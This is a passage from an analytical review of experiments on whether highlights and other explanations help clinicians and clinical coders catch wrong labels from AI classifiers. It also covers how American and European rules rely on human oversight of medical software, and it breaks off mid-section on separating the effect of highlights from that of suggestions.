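Explanations may persuade readers in these studies simply by being present. In the conceptual paper *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that something that looks like an explanation can create trust even when its content is random. If so, a heatmap makes readers more likely to accept a label, whichever words it highlights, because the classifier seems to have reasons.

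The other account, from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), is that people accept a label without checking when checking seems too much work. If so, highlights should reduce over-reliance only where they make checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. They should therefore reduce it more on a long discharge summary than on a three-sentence biopsy report.

Lai and Tan's random heatmap is the best evidence that the mere presence of highlights increases reliance. The effort account can explain why highlights in hotel reviews didn't reduce over-reliance, since they gave readers nothing to check, but it doesn't explain why a random heatmap increased reliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also partly fits the mere-presence account. Participants followed a program's predictions more often with a neutral written explanation than with the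 prediction alone. The increase appeared to taper off as the explanations became more persuasive, so people evidently pay some attention to content.

The fact-checking study fits the effort account better. Participants could open the evidence with one click and mostly did, and showing them reasons for the verdict didn't significantly increase their use of wrong verdicts. The tutoring experiment also fits, since the highlights slowed people down and didn't help them catch errors. *Mere presence* would predict more over-reliance in that experiment, but the highlights produced no clear increase, perhaps because so few of the wrong labels had highlights.

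Neither account explains why highlights had opposite effects on whether people accepted wrong labels for beer and book reviews, even though the format was the same and both kinds of review took about 17 seconds to judge. The effect seems to have depended on whether people could recognize the mistake once they looked.

Highlights that make checking easier can also lead readers to check less. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights on the facts that a language model takes from a question and uses in its answer. With highlights, people judged answers nearly 25% faster, but they were also more inclined to believe that an answer was right. Half the answers in the test were wrong. *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve accuracy in normal use because language models are right more often than wrong. The registrar example uses the same break-even reasoning.

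Both accounts probably apply. Any highlight makes readers somewhat more likely to accept the label, but they resist a wrong label when the highlighted passage makes the correct answer clear enough for them to see the mistake quickly. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) describes a case where the passage was less clear. Readers judged an answer about the number of teams in baseball's National League. The supporting passage contained the right number, 15, but many readers accepted 30 because another phrase in the passage matched the wording of the question more closely.

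Highlighting "carcinoma" can also lead readers to accept a wrong label, but those who read the whole sentence will see "no evidence of" just before the word and can easily reject the label.

### From lay readers to experts

Most participants in these experiments were online workers, and Bansal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis. The effects certainly shouldn't be assumed to be the same size for experts. A worker who can't recognize fake reviews benefits from following almost any decent classifier, but a registrar who would sort 95% of reports correctly on her own has much more to lose from accepting its mistakes.

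The tutors provide a little evidence about professionals. With the label alone, they accepted 79% of right labels and 66% of wrong ones, a gap of 13 points. Lay readers accepted 87% and 76%, a gap of 11 points. The tutors were more skeptical in general but hardly better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They were also no better than lay readers at judging the messages without help, so they may be a poor guide to how a pathologist or an experienced coder would behave.

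Experts may resemble the book-review readers when the classifier's mistake is obvious to anyone who knows the field, as a misread negation usually is. Other mistakes, such as mistaking a rare cell type for a common one, are harder to spot, and in those cases a plausible highlight could persuade even a specialist.

Working conditions also matter. Chen and colleagues point out that people in an experiment may try harder to be accurate than teachers who are tired and short of time, and tired, rushed clinicians are probably like the teachers. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study also learned the right answer after every decision. A registrar who accepts the wrong tumor type may never find out, so she has less chance to learn which of the classifier's labels to doubt.

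## Do explanations change clinicians' decisions?

American and European rules for medical software both rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. In the American rules, another factor is whether clinicians can see the reasons behind a recommendation. It therefore matters in law as well as in medicine whether seeing those reasons changes what clinicians do.

### The assumption in the law

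In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January 29 that replaced a version from January 6. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgment. It must also be intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

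Because of the first condition, heatmaps on images and highlights in reports have very different legal statuses. Software that analyzes a chest X-ray is a device, however well it explains its output. But the radiologist's written report on the X-ray counts as medical information, so software that classifies the report could qualify for the exemption. Its developer might well point to the highlights as the basis for the output that clinicians can review. FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, according to an article in the National Law Review. That seems sensible, since a highlighted word is of little use for review if the clinician has no time to read the sentence around it.

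*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the European Union's AI Act as requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, with measures that let people monitor the system and intervene. Article 14 of the Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Suppliers must enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, interpret the system's output correctly and override it. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

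Neither text requires evidence that clinicians catch mistakes. The FDA condition is about what the software is meant to make possible, while the European article is about what overseers are able to do. Both rest on the assumption that a clinician who can see the reasons and knows about the danger will use her own judgment. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

### Images, tables and prose

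Most of these experiments used images or tables, and an explanation is harder to check in some formats than in others. A heatmap on a chest X-ray marks an area without identifying what the classifier found there. A colored patch near the heart could mean an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung or a pacemaker wire, and the clinician has to work out which. For a table of test results, the explanation is usually a list of the values that counted most. The clinician can easily confirm that a value is correct, but can't easily tell whether it deserved so much weight.

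Highlighted text should be the easiest of the three to check, because the rest of the sentence is right beside the highlighted word. Highlights might therefore help clinicians catch wrong labels more often than image heatmaps do. But text could also be more persuasive, because a highlighted word already looks like a reason for the label, while a colored patch on an X-ray needs interpreting first.

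### Does an explanation add anything to the advice?

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. They saw only the case for some patients, and for others they also saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient data most affected the suggestion. The AI suggestions significantly changed the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase the effect of the suggestions.

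This explanation is fairly similar to highlighting, because both show which inputs mattered. But the experiment measured how much the advice influenced the doses, not whether the doses improved. The doctors also couldn't look up the right dose in a text, whereas a coder or registrar can often find the right label in the report.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that did measure accuracy, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under three conditions in sequence. They got 82.5% right without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant, and some of it could reflect practice, since the heatmap came last. As in the dosing experiment, nearly all the effect came from the AI's advice.

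Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, found that recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of clinicians' antidepressant choices. They asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. Each clinician judged some cases alone and others with a recommendation and one of several forms of explanation. A choice counted as accurate if it agreed with the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

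Choosing an antidepressant is a hard test for explanations because it requires judgment, and nothing in the vignette proves a choice wrong. The experiment is therefore more relevant to labels that experts might dispute, such as a tumor type, than to errors such as misread negations.

### When the advice is wrong

Averages like these can hide what happens when the system makes a mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. They judged two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one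 that would, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps on the X-rays as well as the predictions, and 231 to see only the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost:

| What clinicians saw | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
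| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians lost 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Both figures are needed, because a paper that cites only the 9.1-point loss can give the impression that the heatmaps caused the harm, and one that cites only the 11.3-point loss leaves out the explanations. The difference of about two points was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that heatmaps fell well short of undoing the damage.

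Highlighted text might help clinicians notice this type of bias more than a highlighted X-ray does. On an X-ray, a clue to the patient's age appears only as a colored patch. In a written report, a faithful display would highlight "84-year-old", and most clinicians would recognize that age alone is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. If the display highlighted "infiltrate" instead, the bias would be as hard to see as on an X-ray.

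Jacobs and colleagues also included wrong recommendations. When these came with simple, easily understood explanations, clinicians chose significantly less accurately than when they chose alone. Highlights are about as simple as explanations can be, so this result is a reason not to assume that a clear display is safe.

The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. In it, 41 clinicians used AI advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong advice.

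Earlier work by the same team suggests two reasons. Some doctors and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they found them irrelevant, repetitive or too slow to read. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Highlights might reduce skipping, since they add no extra text, but they don't stop a reader from looking only for confirmation.

### Doctors who receive a bare label

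Clinicians can also follow wrong labels that come with no explanation. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The physicians learned the outcome after every decision.

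The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "highly sensitive" label and only 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Vinas and colleagues suggest that the label influenced the evidence the physicians saw. The physicians saw fewer recoveries in the second group because they treated fewer patients there.

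Following the label was reasonable at first, since the physicians had nothing else to go on. Someone using a report classifier has an advantage over them because she can check the label against the report. But the physicians got feedback on all 60 patients and still did not learn that the labels were wrong. Experience with a faulty classifier may therefore not be enough to make a registrar or coder doubt it, even if she learns of its mistakes.

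### Moles, rashes and expertise

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent experiment, compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026, but the figures here come from the preprint. Each participant judged 12 skin images and saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model.

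Lay people had to distinguish melanoma from a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of each person's 12 images. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% overall, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
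| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Adding the heatmap had very little effect compared with showing the prediction alone. Written explanations had the largest effect in both columns, and the extra loss from wrong advice was statistically significant. These explanations seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at telling when to follow it.

In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. Its written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which was partly true and is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A dark highlight on "carcinoma" in a report that rules out carcinoma could mislead in much the same way.

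The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses, mostly for four conditions that doctors have trouble recognizing on dark skin. The AI, which was right about 79% of the time, raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions hardly lowered that accuracy, whichever explanation the physicians saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise to resist the AI's errors.

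That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong AI advice could lower their accuracy very little. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would show no drop in accuracy, even though she had followed bad advice. Lay people started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

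Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who got images right only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar weakness, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of those images right would still miss all of them, and so count as deferential, about 70% to 78% of the time.

A group of 320 medical students did the same task and included more deferential participants than the physician group. This may well be because experience protects against bad advice, but less skilled people are also more likely to miss those images on their own, which makes them look more deferential.

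The physicians gained the most, 25.8 points, from the AI's prediction and confidence alone and the least, 17.7 points, from written explanations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant in the preprint. Heatmaps and written explanations each raised the physicians' confidence significantly, by about three points. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than without AI, so the explanations may have helped them judge when they were likely to be right.

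A coder or registrar resembles these physicians in her knowledge of the subject but, like the lay participants, she could lose a lot of accuracy from a wrong label, so neither group's results clearly show what she would do.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

The same experiment varied when participants saw the AI's answer. In half the conditions, they decided first and then saw it. In the other half, they saw it immediately and were asked to reconsider after it was hidden.

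Whether the AI's answer came first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or physicians, but it did seem to affect deference. When the AI's answer came first, the share of deferential lay people rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

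The evidence for physicians is thin. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, around 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to about four physicians. The idea is still plausible, and nothing about it is specific to images. Most report classifiers would show the label as soon as the expert opens the report, often above the text, so she would see the machine's answer before forming an opinion. With highlights, she may also read the colored words first.

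### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Written explanations look more promising in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

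| | Brief answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the control group | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think this gain came from the reasoning helping radiologists see when the advice was wrong. The last row gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the full reasoning as with the brief answer. Still, it is reassuring after the results for lay people that the reasoning did not make radiologists more likely to accept mistakes.

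Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when asked to reason step by step. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step format still did better than the others. But when they instead kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, they found no significant benefit from that format. They point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the advice probably mattered most.

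The 80% for the list is alarming, but it should be read with similar caution. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the brief answer and four with the reasoning. These were not all the same cases, and some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diagnoses. The same could happen with software that offers several candidate labels for a report, each with its own highlights. An expert might compare the candidates and miss that none is right.

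The patient descriptions averaged about 55 words, while the step-by-step explanations averaged 189. Radiologists could check any claim about the patient's history against the description in seconds, and they were trained to check claims about the scan. A free-text rationale for a short biopsy report would be about as easy to check, but one for a long discharge summary would be harder unless it pointed to the exact sentences it relied on.

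### Higher accuracy, lower trust

Clinicians' decisions improved while their trust fell in an experiment on diagnosing strep throat. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. They used a smartphone photo and a description to judge whether each patient had strep throat. For the first four patients, they also used the Centor score, an established checklist of symptoms. For the next four, they saw an AI prediction with one of three kinds of supporting information: figures on the AI's performance, bars showing how much signs such as pus and redness contributed to the prediction, or similar cases.

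| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with bars for each sign | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases recognized | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Strep-free cases recognized | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Average trust, on a 7-point scale | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Strep-free patients referred for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

The participants recognized far more strep cases with AI, but they trusted the AI less than the checklist. The drop in trust was significant for the performance figures and the bars, and participants in those two groups also sent significantly more healthy patients for a test. Gomez and colleagues think familiarity explains much of the lower trust, because clinicians know the Centor score and medical organizations endorse it.

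The gain in accuracy is little evidence about the effect of explanations. No group saw the AI's prediction without supporting information, so the prediction alone could have produced the whole improvement. The comparison also favored the AI, because its screen showed "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave even the true strep cases only an 11% to 17% chance of infection. A participant who read that as "probably not strep" was using the score sensibly. The researchers also wrote the AI's answers and made them all correct, so agreeing with the AI always meant being right, and the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

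The bars are the closest of the three to a two-color text heatmap, since they showed which signs counted for and against strep. They were also easy to check against the photo. The group that saw the bars recognized the fewest healthy patients, significantly fewer than the group that saw similar cases, but this is weak evidence because each participant judged only two healthy patients. The gap between trust and decisions is more likely to apply to reports, because it depends on people's attitudes to an unfamiliar tool rather than on the format of the evidence.

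Other experiments also found that clinicians' opinions of a system poorly predicted how they used it. The intensive care doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions. In the radiology experiment, participants found the three formats about equally helpful but performed quite differently with them. In the drug experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

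### How often researchers measure trust and decisions

The clinical literature still relies heavily on questionnaires. Rosenbacke and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2023 for studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust and found only ten. Explanations increased trust in five, had mixed effects in two, and had no effect or no clear result in three. Eight studies measured trust with surveys and two with interviews. The studies ranged in size from two physicians to 295, and one did not report how many clinicians took part.

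One of the ten also measured diagnostic accuracy. In that experiment, 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors and 106 radiologists read X-rays, some with marks that showed the reason for the advice. The marks had little effect on trust in either group. The radiologists' diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with the marks, but the emergency and internal medicine doctors' diagnoses were, a benefit that a trust questionnaire alone would have missed.

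Strong and colleagues reviewed a much larger body of work, 140 studies of clinicians and AI from January 2015 to October 2025. Decisions were not a rarity there, since 86 of the studies compared people's performance with and without AI. But only 57 measured trust, and they did so in the following ways, with some studies using more than one:

| How the study measured trust | Studies (of 57) |
|---|---|
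| Questionnaires | 41 |
| Interviews and similar methods | 19 |
| Behavior, such as overriding the AI | 17 |
| Whether trust matched the AI's correctness | 6 |

Only the last row bears on over-reliance, and it covers about 4% of the studies in the review. Strong and colleagues conclude that the literature is too inconsistent to show how far stated trust and actual reliance diverge, or in which direction.

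The review's findings on explanations are also mixed. Of 53 studies that looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret or improved accuracy, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance, so at least seven reported both. One experiment in the review deliberately mixed right and wrong recommendations and found that explanations improved overall performance, measured as accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Explanations can evidently help clinicians tell good advice from bad, although most of the experiments discussed here did not show this.

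Very little of this evidence concerns text. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 88 of the 140 studies were about diagnostic interpretation and only 11 were about administrative work and documentation, the category that includes diagnosis coding. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues found, seven used images, three used tables, and none tested highlighted words in a report.

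## Do highlights help clinical coders?

Unlike most of the experiments on clinicians, studies of clinical coding have tested text classifiers with their intended users, real medical reports and real diagnosis codes. Four of these studies measured coders' speed or accuracy. Coders had highlights in two of them and probably in a third, but none of the four compared the same suggestions with and without highlights.

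### The coder's task and screen

In the Chinese hospitals that Gao and colleagues studied, doctors write a long account of the patient's stay and a short list of diseases and operations. Doctors often use informal names in the list, and some entries are wrong, missing or too broad, such as "stroke" with no mention of whether a clot or a bleed caused it, so the coder has to check the list against the long account. In Scandinavia, junior doctors usually choose the codes and medical secretaries check them, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites a Swedish report that 22% of the main diagnoses in hospital cancer care were wrong.

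Coders also follow rules that the record doesn't contain. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a disease in the patient's history should get a code only if it affected the patient's care during the current stay. Suppose a woman is in the hospital with pneumonia, and her record mentions a breast cancer that surgeons removed years ago. The software might suggest the code for breast cancer and highlight "breast cancer" in her history. The highlight correctly shows where the record mentions the disease, but the code is wrong. To reject it, the coder has to read the words around the highlight and know the rule.

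Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, describe a typical coding screen from a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. It displays the record, and one button runs the classifier, which returns a checklist of codes with descriptions and confidence scores. The coder ticks the codes she accepts, uses a search bar to add any that are missing, and saves the result. Highlights appear only if she clicks another button, which colors the key terms in the record.

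One of the hospital's classifiers is a hierarchical attention network (HAN), which gives attention weights to words and then to sentences. As described, it computes one set of weights for the whole record, so if the display colors both "pneumonia" and "breast cancer", the coder can't tell which suggested code each term supports. Gao and colleagues' software, CliniCoCo, avoids this problem by computing separate weights for each code, as CAML does.

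### What professional coders accept as evidence

Only one of the people with coding experience who rated LIME and SHAP was a professional coder. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022) collected far more data from professional coders for *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans*. They asked six certified coders and two people with no coding experience to rate the evidence for 3,813 codes that their software had predicted from American discharge summaries.

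Each code came with two snippets of text, both in CAML's format of four high-scoring words with five more on either side. One snippet's scores came from the classifier's attention weights, and the other's came from a simpler model that Kim and colleagues had trained to imitate the classifier. The lay raters found 80% of the attention snippets informative, and the coders found 62% informative. For the imitation model's snippets, the figures were 57% for the lay raters and 9% for the coders.

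The coders evidently saw that many medical-sounding phrases did not support the code beside them. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that highlights may not persuade coders as easily as they persuade online workers. But the coders rated snippets on a question sheet and did not have to accept or reject codes, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the snippets make coders faster or more accurate. They also don't report separate ratings for right and wrong codes, so the coders may have been as strict about good evidence for right codes as about bad evidence for wrong ones.

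One of their examples shows how much the display format can matter. For the tooth decay code, the four words with the most attention were "and right heart catheterization". The snippet looked relevant only because the next five words included "dental extractions". A heatmap that colored only the top four words would have looked irrelevant to the code, even with the same classifier and scores.

### Nine coders and three versions of CliniCoCo

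Gao and colleagues tested CliniCoCo on nine coders from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. All nine coded the same ten records, with three coders using each of the software's three versions. The manual version showed the record and let coders search for codes. The simplified version added the classifier's suggestions. The full version also had a heatmap, similar past cases and a slider for the confidence cut-off. Each group of three apparently had one senior coder with more than five years' experience, one junior coder and one intern.

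Gao and colleagues measured recall, the share of the correct codes that the coder entered, and precision, the share of the entered codes that were correct. Both were higher with suggestions than without, and highest with the full version. The senior coder who used the full version reached 0.95 on both. Coders with suggestions took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than coders working by hand. The full version was slightly slower than the simplified one, perhaps because coders spent time adjusting its extra functions.

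Interns gained the most from the software, but the intern with the full version did slightly worse than the classifier alone. The comparison covered the whole range of cut-offs, so an intern who accepted every suggestion at a fixed cut-off would have matched the classifier. The intern therefore probably made the list of codes worse by removing right codes or adding wrong ones, despite having the heatmap and the similar cases.

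The heatmap, the similar cases or the slider could equally well explain the difference between the full and simplified versions. The simplified version may also have used a weaker classifier, which would have given its users worse suggestions. According to Gao and colleagues, it left out all their collaborative strategies, some of which are part of the classifier's training. In a separate test, leaving out one large batch of training records lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.69.

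Three people per version are also too few to average out differences in skill. Gao and colleagues report that the software can raise senior coders' F1 from 0.72 to more than 0.93, but each coder used only one version, so this compares different people, one of whom may have been better at the job.

Coders with the full version corrected many more errors than those working by hand, and did about three times as well on missing codes. The researchers had planted these errors in the doctors' lists of diseases by making some entries vaguer, replacing some and deleting others. The software helped coders catch errors in these lists, but the article doesn't report how often they caught the classifier's errors, so this result isn't evidence about over-reliance.

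In interviews, the coders said they preferred a slightly lower cut-off, which gives them more suggestions and saves some searching. A lower cut-off also produces more wrong suggestions, each with its own highlights. The published summary of the interviews reports opinions on the layout, the similar cases and the cut-off, but none on the heatmap.

### Three other studies of coders at work

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, tested a classifier's suggestions on eight coders in Taiwan. Chomutare and colleagues had 15 participants code notes online in their Scandinavian trial, and Dai and colleagues followed ten certified coders through 13 weeks of ordinary work in Kaohsiung. None of the four articles reports how many wrong suggestions coders accepted.

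| Study | What it compared | Did coders see highlights? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Manual coding, suggestions, and suggestions with extra functions | Yes, in the full version |
| Chen and colleagues | Coding before and after suggestions became available | Apparently not during the test |
| Chomutare and colleagues | Coding with and without the software | Probably |
| Dai and colleagues | Manual coding and three classifiers | With one of the classifiers |

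### Better codes from suggestions alone

Chen and colleagues' software can highlight the words that support a code, but it does so on a separate tab for training new coders. During the test, the eight coders saw only the predicted codes. Each coder first worked on ten records without the predicted codes and then on five different records with them. A ninth, more experienced coder provided the correct answers.

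The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 without the suggestions to 0.922 with them, a statistically significant gain. Highlights apparently did not contribute to it, which is a good reason not to credit them with similar gains in other studies. But the coders always worked without the suggestions first, so practice or easier records could explain some of the improvement.

Like overall accuracy, F1 can't show whether coders caught the classifier's mistakes. It combines precision and recall, and for a single record it works out as

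F1 = 2 × right codes entered / (codes entered + codes needed)

Suppose a record needs ten codes, and the software suggests ten, of which nine are right:

| What the coder does | Right codes entered | Wrong codes entered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Accepts every suggestion | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Rejects the wrong suggestion and one right one | 8 | 0 | 0.89 |

A coder who accepts everything gets the highest score, so an increase like the one in Taiwan could occur whether coders check carefully or don't check at all.

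Two of the eight coders did worse with suggestions. One of them scored 0.980 without help and 0.951 with it. Wrong suggestions might have misled her, but with only five records, a single difficult one might equally explain the drop.

The suggestions did not save time. The median time per record was 5 minutes 39 seconds without them and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. The coders said that a record normally takes them 20 to 40 minutes, so the test records were probably simple. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their platform shortens coding from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds. The 30 seconds covers only the software's prediction, which the coder still has to check.

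### Faster software or faster coders?

The Scandinavian trial did find a large saving, but only on longer notes. Its software, Easy-ICD, suggests five to seven codes for notes about digestive diseases. Participants coded ten long notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. One group had the software for the short notes and the other had it for the long notes. The median times per note were:

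| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (nine people) | 270 seconds, without software | 119 seconds, with software |
| Group 2 (six people) | 121.5 seconds, with software | 101.5 seconds, without software |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the software saved 123 seconds, or 46%, on long notes. People with the software were slightly slower on short notes, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that such tools are most useful for long notes, which seems reasonable, since a coder can read a short note almost as quickly as a list of suggestions.

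However, the second group was faster both with the software and without it. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people in the first group were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in the second. Norwegians can usually read Swedish, but probably not as fast as Swedes can. The four medians would fit equally well if the software cut coding time by 27% on every note, long or short, and the second group worked 38% faster. The trial can't distinguish this from the published explanation because different people coded each type of note.

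Accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones. Neither gain was statistically significant.

The trial report attributes the difference between the two screens to the AI suggestions and doesn't discuss highlights. But the trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), lists a "color-coded visualization to explain the suggestions" as part of the screen. The team didn't change the software after the protocol, so participants who saw the suggestions probably saw the colors too. If so, the trial measured the combined effect of the suggestions and the colors.

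In their protocol, the researchers also planned to examine how often coders adopt wrong suggestions, but the trial report contains no such analysis. They may already have the data to measure this over-reliance, because the software logged every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, changed or ignored it.

### Thirteen weeks in Kaohsiung

The Kaohsiung trial is much closer to everyday work. Ten coders rotated weekly between manual coding and three classifiers and processed 10,688 discharge summaries. From time to time, the software asked them how satisfied they were. Only HAN came with highlights, but it was also by far the least accurate of the three:

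| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN, with highlighted terms | 0.34 | 0.17 | Least | Lowest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | Most | Middle |
| BioMistral | 0.78 | 0.73 | Middle | Highest |

Coders liked the software with highlights least, but this is weak evidence about highlights because the software's suggestions were poor. About two thirds of HAN's suggestions were wrong, and it found only one in six of the codes the records needed. Good highlights would hardly make up for that. The coders also may not have used the highlights much, since the hospital's earlier version of the screen showed them only when someone pressed a button, and Dai and colleagues don't report how often anyone did.

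Coders worked significantly faster with HAN than by hand. This is more surprising, because HAN made so few right suggestions that they still had to find most of the codes themselves. Changing conditions during the trial may explain the difference. Coders used the software for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so much of the manual work came early, when they had less practice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes in workload and staffing could also have affected the times. More worryingly, coders may have searched the record less thoroughly when they had a list of suggestions.

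The coders' accuracy would help to settle this. The abstract states that accuracy was maintained, but the main article gives no figures for it. The classifiers' accuracy figures are no substitute, because Dai and colleagues apparently calculated them by comparing the suggestions with the codes that the coders finally saved. This method counts a wrong suggestion as right if a coder accepts it, so a classifier appears more accurate the more coders over-rely on it.

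Less experienced coders were less satisfied with the software than senior coders, although interns gained the most from it in the CliniCoCo experiment. Both findings come from very few people, but they fit the pattern among clinicians, whose opinion of a system was a poor guide to how much it helped them.

### Separating the highlight from the suggestion

When a coder starts using software with highlights, the change in her performance has two parts:

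total change = (suggestions alone − manual coding) + (suggestions with highlights − suggestions alone)

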